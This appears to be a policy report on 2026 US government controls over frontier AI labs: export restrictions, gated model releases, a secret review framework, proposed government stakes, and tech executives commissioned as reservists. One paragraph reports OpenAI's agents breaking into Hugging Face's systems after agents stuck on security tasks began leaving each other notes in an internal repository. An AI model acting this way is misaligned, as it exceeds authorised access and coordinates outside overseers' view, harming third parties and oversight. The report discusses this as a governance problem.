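Lutnick relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to a second letter, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

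Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government evaluators, share threat intelligence before publishing it, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued work that had begun almost two years earlier. But Anthropic made these commitments in a settlement after the government had shut down its newest products, so they are poor evidence of what it would have offered freely. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That standard is much broader than preventing cyberattacks.

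### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic was still negotiating. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to around 20 government-approved organisations without naming them, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

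| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Export-control letter | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Access on 26 June | Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list; Fable 5 for nobody outside the company | About 20 approved organisations |
| General access | Fable 5 on 1 July | 9 July |

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Cyber Security News (2026), which quotes his memo, adds that Lutnick reportedly advised OpenAI not to launch without approval from several agencies. OpenAI could have refused, but Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so OpenAI knew he could act against a model without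 warning.

Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted by teiss. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

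The restriction also divided Trump's supporters. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that limiting access departed from the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The restriction delayed OpenAI by thirteen days. The effect on its customers depended on whether they were on the list, because a security company with two weeks' exclusive use of a better tool for finding flaws can offer clients something its competitors can't.

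### What Gold Eagle controls

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run it with help from private companies, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The clearinghouse coordinates searches for flaws, because organisations may otherwise duplicate work, as when a bank and a hospital both use AI to scan the same open-source program. It also checks the results and helps send repairs to the organisations that need them most urgently. The White House's announcement (2026) does not mention deciding who may use a model.

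Three days later CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would do that. Its story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two people familiar with the matter. One said the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could have new models. Programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval for their partners, according to the story. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases, and that labs choose whether to take part in testing and alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

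The text of the June order supports the official's account of Gold Eagle. The clause that created the clearinghouse deals only with vulnerabilities, and a different clause describes the choice of trusted partners as a joint decision. CNBC's anonymous source may have confused the two, or officials may have merged them in practice.

The official's broader claim does not fit the events of June, when Mythos 5 returned only to organisations on Lutnick's list and the government approved OpenAI's customers one at a time. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argues that a government that controls partner lists has authority over distribution even without legislation. That was true of both companies in late June, but it is less clear whether a lab could now add a partner over an official's objection.

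### The August framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials discussed it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Nolan reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, was unsure whether the text was final.

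What outsiders know comes from people familiar with the discussions.

| Reported term | Open question |
|---|---|
| It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk | How officials define either condition |
| Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days before release | What happens if officials want more time |
| Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch | Whether later changes require another review |
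| Reviewers keep the model in a high-security environment and log access to it | Whether a lab's own staff can go on using the model |
| Officials from several agencies run the review | Who settles disagreements between them |

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That exempts the Chinese models that worry US officials. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 17 July, largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A federal review could do little about a model that a foreign company has already published, but the omission means American labs with closed models accept delays that some competitors avoid. Some open-weight developers, however, fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has approved them.

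A review just before launch also comes too late for some dangers that arise while a lab uses a model internally. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they were partly using an unreleased model. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents stuck on security tasks began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. The reported limits on staff access would address such dangers only during the 30-day review, by which time the lab might have been using the model internally for months.

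In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the previews. Companies that know the rules can plan a launch around them, while others may discover late that they need another month. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Would-be customers were also confused. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership of the trusted-partner programme might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

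The secrecy makes it hard to tell how officials handled the autumn's releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Both models became available to the public, but that doesn't show whether they passed a full review, passed a shorter one, or skipped review because the labs declined to submit them.

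### The December disclosure on cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they told the US government first. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Both companies will switch to those standards earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027.

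The NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" their own switch. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

Researchers who find a serious flaw normally first tell the people who can fix it, and publishing these methods immediately would have helped attackers. The government was an obvious choice to tell first because it sets cryptographic standards and runs many of the systems at risk. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so early knowledge of a weakness can help it spy as well as defend. The public has to trust that officials and the labs will not keep the details secret longer than the repairs require.

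The joint statement also shows cooperation between two fierce competitors, which disclosed similar findings on the same day and will change their own systems on the same schedule. Shared security concerns could explain this without government direction, since a lab that published alone could have exposed the other's discovery.

### Security and the power to refuse

There is a strong case for some government review of models like Mythos 5. A lab earns money by releasing a model early, but others bear most of the harm if a stranger uses it to attack a hospital. No company can match officials' classified knowledge of foreign hackers and of weak points in the country's infrastructure. The labs' own choice of partners was not neutral, since they often included major business customers. A small water utility might have a better chance of early access if the government helps to choose.

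Some secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worry officials most. But publishing the deadlines, the criteria for trusted partners and the process for challenging a decision would not reveal any test questions, and the administration has given no security reason for withholding this information. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology.

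Informal control also makes favouritism easy. An official could add a friendly company to a partner list, or delay a lab that had criticised the president, and outsiders would see only that some companies got a model before others. Officials would have more reason to favour a lab if the government owned shares in it. There is no direct evidence that officials have chosen partners for political reasons, though nobody outside the process has had the information needed to check. In June, months after designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the government sent it a binding order but sent OpenAI a request. The difference could be because Fable 5 was already on the market and GPT-5.6 was not, and officials restored Anthropic's access within three weeks.

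Kessler's testimony in July made the review less voluntary in practice. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler answered that any company that ignores the process in the June order now knows his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict who gets its models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had already described the controls on Anthropic as in effect a licensing regime that could reach other labs. A company can decline the review, but Commerce could then demand a licence for every foreign user of its model, without the interagency process that an ordinary licence involves.

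Courts offer limited help against this kind of pressure because they are slow compared with the life of a new model. Anthropic sued over the measures that followed the Pentagon dispute and won an injunction in 17 days, which is very fast for a lawsuit. The export controls lasted 18 days, so even if Anthropic had sued on the first day and won just as quickly, it would have gained only a day over negotiating. It complied within hours and publicly disagreed with the order, even though it had fought the Pentagon in two courts. Finished models from two competing labs waited for officials' consent in the same month. On the release-decisions test, this is the clearest sign of dependence in any of the labs' dealings with the government.

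Each restriction lasted less than three weeks, and Sacks and other allies of the president objected to them, so the episode does not show that the government can hold back a model indefinitely. Officials who keep an American model off the market also have to explain why customers should use a Chinese one instead.

### Bills that would put review into law

Anthropic has argued since June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair process that is set by statute and based on technical facts. Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would give the government that power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December.

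| Proposal | Sponsor | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, with Republican support | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of any advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm to others |

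All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan told Fortune that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", rather than in the national-security agencies. Commerce, which sent the June letter, is already a civilian agency, but the proposals would require officials to act under published powers, which companies and Congress could hold them to.

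Schiff's bill would openly create the licence that Trump's order says it does not authorise. A lab might still prefer this to the present arrangement if the law set clear criteria and a deadline for each decision. The SAFE AI Act goes further in one respect, by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Anthropic has also circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. It would let the government block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under that standard, Lutnick would have had to convince a judge before taking Fable 5 off the market, and he probably could not have done so by citing a jailbreak that older models could match. Safety advocates called the draft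 weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

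## Proposed government shares and company executives in uniform

OpenAI has proposed giving the government a stake in the company, though the other labs have shown little interest in doing the same. Officials who can keep a model off the market can change what its maker is worth, so a government that owned shares would gain or lose money from its own decisions. The Army has also made several technology executives part-time officers.

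### How the idea reached the White House

OpenAI first pitched a government stake to the administration in 2025, according to Semafor. Sam Altman had in mind a mix of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests state oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created that year. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a "public wealth fund". AI companies would donate shares to the fund, which would pass the gains on to citizens.

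Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, announced a far more demanding plan on 2 June. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Altman spoke to Sanders about the overlap between their plans, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

On 5 June President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. He later promised to gather "the top 12 or 15 executives" to discuss giving something back to the public, but the meeting had not taken place by mid-June.

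His cabinet had not settled who should hold the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, Semafor reported, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The administration had abandoned an earlier plan for such a fund in 2025 because of concerns about the national debt.

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) says other leading American labs would also give 5% to the government vehicle that would hold OpenAI's stake.

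### Where the talks stand

OpenAI and the government had not announced an agreement by early December 2026. In July a person familiar with the talks called them "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, and little has emerged since. No other lab has publicly agreed to join.

| Company | Known position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proposed giving 5% |
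| Anthropic | Has not discussed a stake with the administration, according to an unnamed source |
| Google | Named as a possible participant, with no public response when the proposal emerged |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Pledged shares to children's accounts instead of the government |
| Meta and Microsoft | Executives reacted coolly in June |
| Nvidia | Chief executive said in June that he had not discussed it with the White House |

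Anthropic's position is less certain than the denial suggests. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* notes that the company declined to comment when Reuters asked. Anthropic has also supported a related idea, "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments before AI disrupts their work, but this does not necessarily mean it wants the government as a shareholder.

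The legal route is also unclear. The government acquired its stake in the chipmaker Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. A deal with the AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress, where Republicans have also resisted the idea. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called it a "head-scratcher".

### What a stake would change

The size of a stake is a poor measure of how much control it brings. A passive fund would collect dividends or occasionally sell shares, and leave decisions to the company. Voting shares would let the government help choose directors or block a merger. A board seat would also give it regular access to the company's plans. A "golden share" can carry a veto over particular decisions even if the government owns almost no other shares.

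| Arrangement | How shareholders' stock reaches the public | Votes and board seats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposal | The company donates 5% to a public fund | Undecided |
| Intel | The government acquired about 10% for $8.9 billion in August 2025 | No board seat, and the government votes with Intel's board on most matters |
| Sanders's bill | The largest AI companies pay a 50% tax in shares | Voting rights and board representation |

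The government's stake in Intel is the closest precedent for a passive holding, and it has been profitable. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, which would make the stake worth more than $40 billion. But Intel gave up its shares in return for federal money, whereas OpenAI would receive nothing directly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that Lichtenberg cites, counts about twenty private companies in which the administration holds shares, rights to buy shares or golden shares.

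Even a 5% stake in OpenAI with full voting rights would give the government little formal control, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. For more control, the government would need a special right written into the deal. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) notes that the parties would have to decide what voting rights the new shares carried, and perhaps renegotiate the Foundation's powers.

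Sanders's bill would transfer much more power, but how much would depend on the class of stock. SpaceX has 8.25 billion shares with one vote each and 5.33 billion with ten. If it paid the tax by issuing one-vote shares until the public fund owned half the company, the fund would have about 18% of the votes, and Elon Musk, who now controls roughly 82%, would still have about 67%. To give the public control of SpaceX, the law would have to require shares with more votes or override the company's voting structure.

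### Buyer, regulator and shareholder

A government that owned part of OpenAI would have three conflicting interests in the company. As a customer, it would want low prices and few limits on use. As a regulator, it might need to delay a dangerous model, whatever the cost to investors. As a shareholder, it would benefit from high prices and early releases. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion.

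That loss would be small beside the federal budget, and no official would bear it personally. Political pressure could matter more. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reports that Trump wants a public stake to enrich Americans. A president who had promised to enrich voters this way would be reluctant to approve a restriction that made the shares fall.

A stake in OpenAI alone would also give officials a reason to treat its competitors badly. By mid-June, while Anthropic was preparing its stock-market listing, the government had blacklisted it twice, as Fortune (2026) put it. If the government had owned OpenAI shares then, every restriction on Anthropic might have looked like an attempt to help that investment, and officials with good security reasons would have struggled to prove otherwise.

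If the government took the same percentage of every lab, it would reduce that favouritism but create a problem economists call *common ownership*. An investor that owns shares in competing companies gains less when one takes customers from another. Economists disagree about how much this weakens competition in practice.

Suppose one lab cuts its prices. Its value rises by $10 billion because it wins new customers, while a rival's falls by $15 billion because it loses customers and has to charge the rest less. A fund that owns 5% of the first lab gains $500 million, but one that owns 5% of both loses $250 million and would have preferred no price cut, even though federal agencies would be among the customers paying less.

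The fund could act on that preference only if it had influence. A passive fund with no votes would have little, though officials could still apply pressure through contracts and the review of new models. A fund with directors at several labs could learn each lab's plans and discourage them from competing too hard. For this reason, American antitrust law generally forbids the same person from sitting on the boards of two competitors.

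Equal stakes in all the labs would also give the government a reason to protect them from outside competitors. A start-up that undercut them, or a free model that anyone could download, would reduce the value of the public's shares. The government would then have a financial interest in rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Sanders's bill on similar grounds, warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". His warning applies more to the bill than to OpenAI's offer, because the bill would give the government half the shares, with votes and board seats, making it the most powerful owner of several rival labs. A single fund holding those shares could turn the labs into an integrated bloc. A passive 5% stake would not do so by itself, but it would give the labs and the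 government a common interest in high valuations.

### The case for sharing the gains

Supporters reply that a few companies may capture an enormous share of the income from AI while other people lose their jobs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in June that the main challenge in such a world would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", according to Fortune (2026). Many people own no shares. At the launch of Trump Accounts in July, a speaker said that 38% of American families had no exposure to the stock market (White House, *President Trump Rings in Trump Accounts with Historic Opening Bell Ceremony*, 2026).

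A 5% stake would do little to solve that. The table divides several possible funds among about 340 million residents, with each fund assumed to pay out 4% of its value a year. The second row uses Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its listing and SpaceX's share price in late November.

| Fund | Value | Per resident | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
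| 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | About $204 billion | $600 | $24 |
| Sanders's fund, at his office's projection | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |

Even these payments would require the fund to sell shares, because the labs are unlikely to pay dividends soon. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he expected none "in any normal sense for a very long time". OpenAI's own documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Lichtenberg, who called a stake in such companies "a bailout in a blazer". OpenAI's proposal would not itself be a bailout, because the government would not put in any money, but it could lead to one if officials later rescued the company to protect the public's shares.

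Taxes are an alternative to government shares. Federal corporate income tax already takes 21% of taxable profits, a larger claim on a profitable lab's earnings than a 5% stake would be. Some critics of the proposal would add a tax on tokens. A tax leaves control with the company and doesn't require the government to own shares in competing companies, though it still gives the Treasury an interest in their success. The advantage of shares is that they can capture a rise in a company's value years before it makes a taxable profit.

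Investors who spoke to Axios doubted OpenAI's motives. One, who owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought the offer was more of a "political move" to win the administration's favour than a way to share wealth. The timing gives some reason for suspicion, since officials were deciding when OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 widely. But OpenAI had been promoting the idea since 2025, well before that review began.

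### SpaceX gives shares to children

Companies can also give shares directly to the public, without making the government an owner. On 25 November SpaceX said it would issue one new share to every active Trump Account, and Musk promised to match it from his own holdings. According to *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026), the two gifts would be worth almost $18 billion, or about $255 per child, if all nearly 70 million accounts qualify. SpaceX has not said whether accounts still unclaimed by parents will qualify.

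The company planned to transfer its shares in December, and Musk will add his in June 2027, when he is first allowed to sell or give away his stock. Families generally have to keep donated shares for five years or until the growth period of the child's account ends, whichever comes first.

The new shares will dilute the ownership of SpaceX's other shareholders by about 0.5%, so they will fund part of the gift. Their voting power will fall by only about 0.1%, and Musk will keep control. The public will get some of the gains but have almost no say in how the company develops AI.

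The administration had spoken to SpaceX about donating stock before the gift, according to Semafor's *SpaceX, US government discuss stock donation for Trump Accounts* (2026), and Trump had publicly suggested that Musk might contribute. SpaceX has good reason to please the president because it does so much federal business. Musk also has his own reasons to give, as he has long courted small investors. No public evidence shows that officials threatened SpaceX or offered it anything in return.

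### Detachment 201

The Army has brought technology executives into its own ranks through Detachment 201, a reserve unit also known as the Executive Innovation Corps. It commissioned the first four as lieutenant colonels in June 2025:

- Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer
- Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research leader who was advising Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up
- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir
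- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta

Career officers usually take more than a decade to reach that rank. Members of the unit serve at least 112 hours a year, or fourteen working days, and can do some of it remotely, according to *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026).

The executives advise senior leaders and sometimes spend time with ordinary units. The first group worked on supply chains for munitions, investment in weapons factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and defence against drones. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said they had also helped the Army place software developers in operational units and adapt self-driving car technology for robots in the air and at sea. He argued that soldiers respond differently to an adviser in uniform, and said the executives can be deployed.

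Palantir, Meta and OpenAI all want military business, which creates a clear conflict of interest. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) describes the Army's safeguards. Members must file confidential financial disclosures, take ethics training every year and stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests. Lawyers review each task, and members cannot take part in choosing suppliers. Miller said that Sankar, for example, could not work on AI programmes as a reservist and had helped manage talent instead.

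These rules should stop an executive from steering a contract to an employer, but they do less to limit influence over general policy. An adviser who persuades the Army to rely more on autonomous systems can increase demand for a whole industry's products before anyone chooses a supplier. Members also learn what the Army needs, which can help a company prepare a bid. Because the disclosures are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers have caught every conflict. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, has asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the appointments break federal conflict-of-interest law, according to The Next Web.

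The Army added three members to its Executive Innovation Corps on 10 June 2026, from the internet company Cloudflare, the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and the founding team of Facebook's AI research group. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) describes Weil as OpenAI's former chief product officer. None of the seven members joined from Anthropic, Google or xAI, so the unit is weak evidence of a tie between the government and the frontier labs as a group. The OpenAI engineers whom the Pentagon can send to military commands are a closer link, though they remain company employees.

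The scheme is nevertheless growing. The Army has cut the time needed to bring in such officers from more than 18 months to about six months. The Navy has set up an innovation unit that will also recruit technology experts as reserve officers, according to *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026).

### Other personal ties

Musk had a far more powerful government role than any member of Detachment 201. For four months in 2025, he ran DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting project, as a special government employee, a temporary status that let him keep his companies. He fell out publicly with Trump within days of leaving the post, yet xAI won its Pentagon prototype agreement that July. The award suggests that xAI's access did not depend only on Musk's friendship with the president.

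People have also moved from government to the AI labs. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and his knowledge of intelligence work is valuable to a company selling to the Pentagon. His appointment gives the government no formal authority over OpenAI, because he is a retired general and no longer takes orders from the government.

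Officials can have a financial interest in a lab without ever working there, especially now that Anthropic and SpaceX are public companies. NOTUS reported in *An Army Under Secretary Purchased Stock in a Major Defense Contractor* that Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock. The Army said the holding was well below the threshold for federal conflict-of-interest rules, and SpaceX has no contracts with the Army. A holding that small is unlikely to influence an official, but the rules don't similarly limit the much larger political interest a government would gain by making every voter a shareholder.

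## Rival explanations of the labs' common behaviour

Within about two months in early 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Google all agreed to let the military use their models on classified networks for lawful purposes. The government may be directing the labs, the labs may have gained control of the policies that apply to them, or each lab may be competing for a customer that its rivals would otherwise win. These explanations are more plausible than personal ties between executives and officials, which are too few to account for all three agreements.

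More than one of these explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. If officials direct the labs, Congress would need to limit the threats officials can make. If the labs have captured the government, stricter conflict-of-interest rules and independent testing would matter more. If competition is responsible, Congress could set the same minimum limits for every contract, so that no lab would lose business by keeping them.

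### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Why the labs' terms match | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| State direction | Officials choose the terms and use contracts, regulation and threats to get them | A lab that refuses loses much more than the contract, and labs comply even when compliance wins them no business |
| Capture | The labs shape the policies that apply to them | Policy follows the labs' proposals, and officials back down when the labs object |
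| Competition | Each lab accepts because a rival would otherwise take the business | Terms match only where the buyer insists, and a lab that cares enough about its limits refuses |

Matching contracts fit all three explanations, so they are weak evidence for any one of them. Better evidence comes from cases where a lab refused, a policy changed, or officials asked for something that brought the lab no business.

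### Direction by the state

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke describe government control over frontier labs increasing one policy at a time. They list thirteen groups of measures, including monitoring a lab's daily operations, restricting its customers, controlling where its staff may work and buying its shares. They expected officials to combine whichever measures met their security concerns, and to take over a lab completely only as a last resort. They thought full nationalization was unlikely because the companies were enormous, their AI work was hard to separate from the rest of their business, and American policymakers believed in private competition.

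One reader objected that these obstacles would matter little if officials became alarmed enough about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The authors replied that owning AI is different from controlling it, and that the government wants only certain kinds of control. It could direct military and cyber uses while leaving most commercial uses alone, which would create a partial bloc.

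Much of this has held up well. Since the essay appeared, the government has restricted OpenAI's customers, used export controls against Anthropic and discussed owning shares in the labs. The essay's prediction that Washington would avoid holding back American AI research unless it had an international agreement has held up less well. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models.

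The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* tests the idea against events up to June 2026 and concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway". It expects control to grow in stages:

1. Officials learn what the labs are building, through reports, evaluations and information about large computing clusters.
2. They attach conditions to training, release and access.
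3. They draw the labs into classified development and direct some of their computing capacity.
4. They take over a lab, but only if the earlier steps fail or a crisis occurs.

On this scale, the United States reached the second stage in June, when officials decided who could use GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. It has also begun parts of the third, because several labs now supply classified networks. According to the essay, even Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China.

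The June restrictions are the best evidence for state direction, because competition cannot easily explain them. OpenAI delayed a finished product at the government's request and won no contract by doing so. A rival could not have taken business from OpenAI by accepting the delay instead. The punishment of Anthropic also fits state direction, since it affected customers and agencies that had no part in the original dispute. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) interpreted the punishment as a sign of how far the administration would go to make large technology companies comply.

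But to direct the labs, officials would need to agree on what they want, and they have often disagreed. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described one group working to phase out Anthropic's models while another tried to give agencies more access to Mythos. The Cairo Review essay likewise describes officials, labs and cloud providers improvising their response to the Fable 5 problem. A divided government can still frighten a company into caution, but it will struggle to direct its conduct consistently.

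Some writers see the treatment of AI as part of a larger pattern. An essay for the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the administration's interventions across the economy make more sense together than one at a time. According to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026), Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, says the administration regulates AI while claiming not to, using tools including trade restrictions, immigration controls, redirected research money and government shareholdings. If they are right, the labs are being treated much like chipmakers and other strategic companies.

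*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues more broadly that governments have always taken authority over the national-security uses of any dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that changes the balance of power between states. This claim is hard to test because its defenders could say that any technology that stayed outside government control never mattered enough to the balance of power. The claim covers only security applications, so it does not predict that officials will control a lab's consumer products or prices.

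### Capture by the labs

Capture happens when an agency starts to serve the industry it oversees. Toh and Ayoub find signs of it in military AI, where industry leaders increasingly influence how the Pentagon buys, tests and supervises technology they profit from. Companies also treat the details of many systems as trade secrets, so the Pentagon may lack the data to check those systems. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon calls some testing and security approvals "blockers", which a new Barrier Removal Board can waive.

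Weak checks can be expensive. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets, but the project never produced an effective prototype, and the Army eventually transferred the contract to Anduril. Autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine made frequent errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming.

Much of Toh and Ayoub's evidence concerns Palantir and Anduril, whose defence revenue has grown faster than that of most comparable contractors. Both depend on military customers far more than the frontier labs do. The labs do advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, which gives them a chance to shape demand for their own products. It is unclear how often officials follow the advice.

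*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) looks for capture in how AI executives write about the future. It argues that they present artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, as a private achievement that entitles companies to govern it. It reads a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei as treating the state mainly as a military and geopolitical instrument that AI firms should try to align with their own interests. The essay can show what Amodei hoped for, but his later experience with the Pentagon suggests he had little power to bring it about.

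The labs have had some success with policy. The White House cut its proposed review period for new models from 90 days to 30 after companies complained, and the General Services Administration narrowed its AI contract clause after industry objections. Officials also took up the idea of a public stake in AI companies after Sam Altman pitched it to them. These cases show that the labs have influence, but ordinary lobbying often achieves as much, and officials may have agreed with the objections.

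Capture of the government by the labs explains some of the softer rules better than it explains the contracts or the punishments. A government the labs controlled would probably not have blacklisted one of the largest of them or forced its main product offline for 18 days. OpenAI publicly opposed the supply-chain-risk designation, which makes it less likely that one lab turned the government against another. Amazon reportedly raised the alarm about Fable 5, but as a large shareholder in Anthropic it had little reason to want the company to fail.

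### Competition for one buyer: a toy example

Rival labs can end up with the same terms even if they never speak to each other and no official gives them an order. Suppose, in a simple model, that the government offers contracts to two labs, A and B, on condition that they give up their own usage limits. The numbers are invented and measure each lab's gain or loss relative to both accepting.

- Keeping its limits is worth 3 to a lab.
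- Refusing alone costs a lab 10, through lost contracts, nervous customers and official punishment.
- If both refuse, each loses only 2, because the government has no other supplier and must negotiate.
- If one refuses, the lab that accepts gains 4 in extra business.

A lab that refuses alone therefore gets 3 − 10 = −7. If both refuse, each gets 3 − 2 = 1.

| | Lab B accepts | Lab B refuses |
|---|---|---|
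| **Lab A accepts** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets −7 |
| **Lab A refuses** | A gets −7, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B accepts, A gets 0 by accepting and −7 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 4 by accepting and 1 by refusing. Accepting is better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both accept and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had refused.

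Suppose A values its limits at 12 instead of 3. If B accepts, A gets 12 − 10 = 2 by refusing and 0 by accepting. If B refuses, A gets 12 − 2 = 10 by refusing and 4 by accepting. A therefore refuses whatever B does. If B still values its limits at 3, it accepts and wins the extra business.

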